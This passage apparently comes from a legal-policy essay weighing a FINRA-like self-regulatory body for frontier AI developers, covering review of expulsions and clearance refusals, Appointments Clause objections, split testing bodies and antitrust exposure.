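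The D.C. Circuit's ruling was preliminary and covered only expulsion, but an AI body that expelled developers before the agency reviewed the decision would probably face the same objection. Waiting for that review would weaken the threat of expulsion slightly. If the review took a year, the developer's $2.5 billion loss in the earlier example would have a present value of about $2.2 billion. The developer would also stay bound by the filing rules during that year, which may benefit the public more than a quick expulsion.

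Refusing to clear a model raises a similar issue, because one refusal can ruin a small company. The Cato Institute argues that a private body's decision to suspend deployment or exclude a laboratory should take effect only after prompt agency review. If that meant a developer could publish during the review, the review would be useless for open weights, because they cannot be recalled once published.

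Congress could solve this by putting the waiting period in the statute, as it did for mergers. The law itself would then require the developer to wait, and the industry body's negative finding would go to the agency as advice. The agency would decide whether to block the release, within the time limits that *Freedman* requires.

### Objections to a FINRA for AI

A more basic objection is that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan (2026) makes this case in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has filed a brief against FINRA in another lawsuit. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, usually with the Senate's consent, to appoint officials who exercise serious executive power. FINRA's staff enforce federal law without being appointed this way. An AI body built the same way would have the same defect,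 and Morgan does not think good policy reasons can excuse it.

Howell rejected this argument in Alpine's case because she regarded FINRA as private. The securities lawyers AltsWire consulted said her ruling was consistent with earlier ones, though narrower challenges might still succeed.

Thomas would also let the supervising agency demand a rule by a deadline, write its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate, enforce the rules directly and hear appeals. This control answers much of the worry about delegation. But Thomas also wants to prevent the president from removing the SRO's board members and give them terms longer than four years, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He sees this insulation as an advantage, while Morgan argues that the Constitution forbids it. Morgan's objection becomes stronger as the board decides more for itself.

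Cato proposes dividing the work among several private bodies. Each would test models for particular dangers under an agency with expertise in that field, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biology. The agencies would keep the coercive powers. Cato also warns that close supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid, and that developers might choose the most lenient body.

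Thomas accepts that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same speed and expertise. He doubts that it would, because good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. Under Cato's scheme, the private testers could pay such salaries, but the agencies would need enough experts of their own to judge the testers' findings.

Cato also suggests that Congress decide whether a developer may deploy a model under interim safeguards during an appeal. Interim deployment could work for a hosted model but not for open weights.

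### Antitrust

*Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust as the main legal constraint on industry self-regulation. Competitors may not agree to shut out a rival, and a safety standard can hide such an agreement. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code. The Supreme Court held that the makers were not immune from an antitrust suit. Companies that sell access to closed models could face a similar suit if they voted to block a free competitor.

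Congress could exempt the body's safety decisions from antitrust law, as Thomas proposes. Close supervision by an agency would make abuse less likely. He suggests that, until Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would protect participating developers from antitrust liability. They could then write testing guidelines together, but the agreement would not give them authority over a developer that declined to join.
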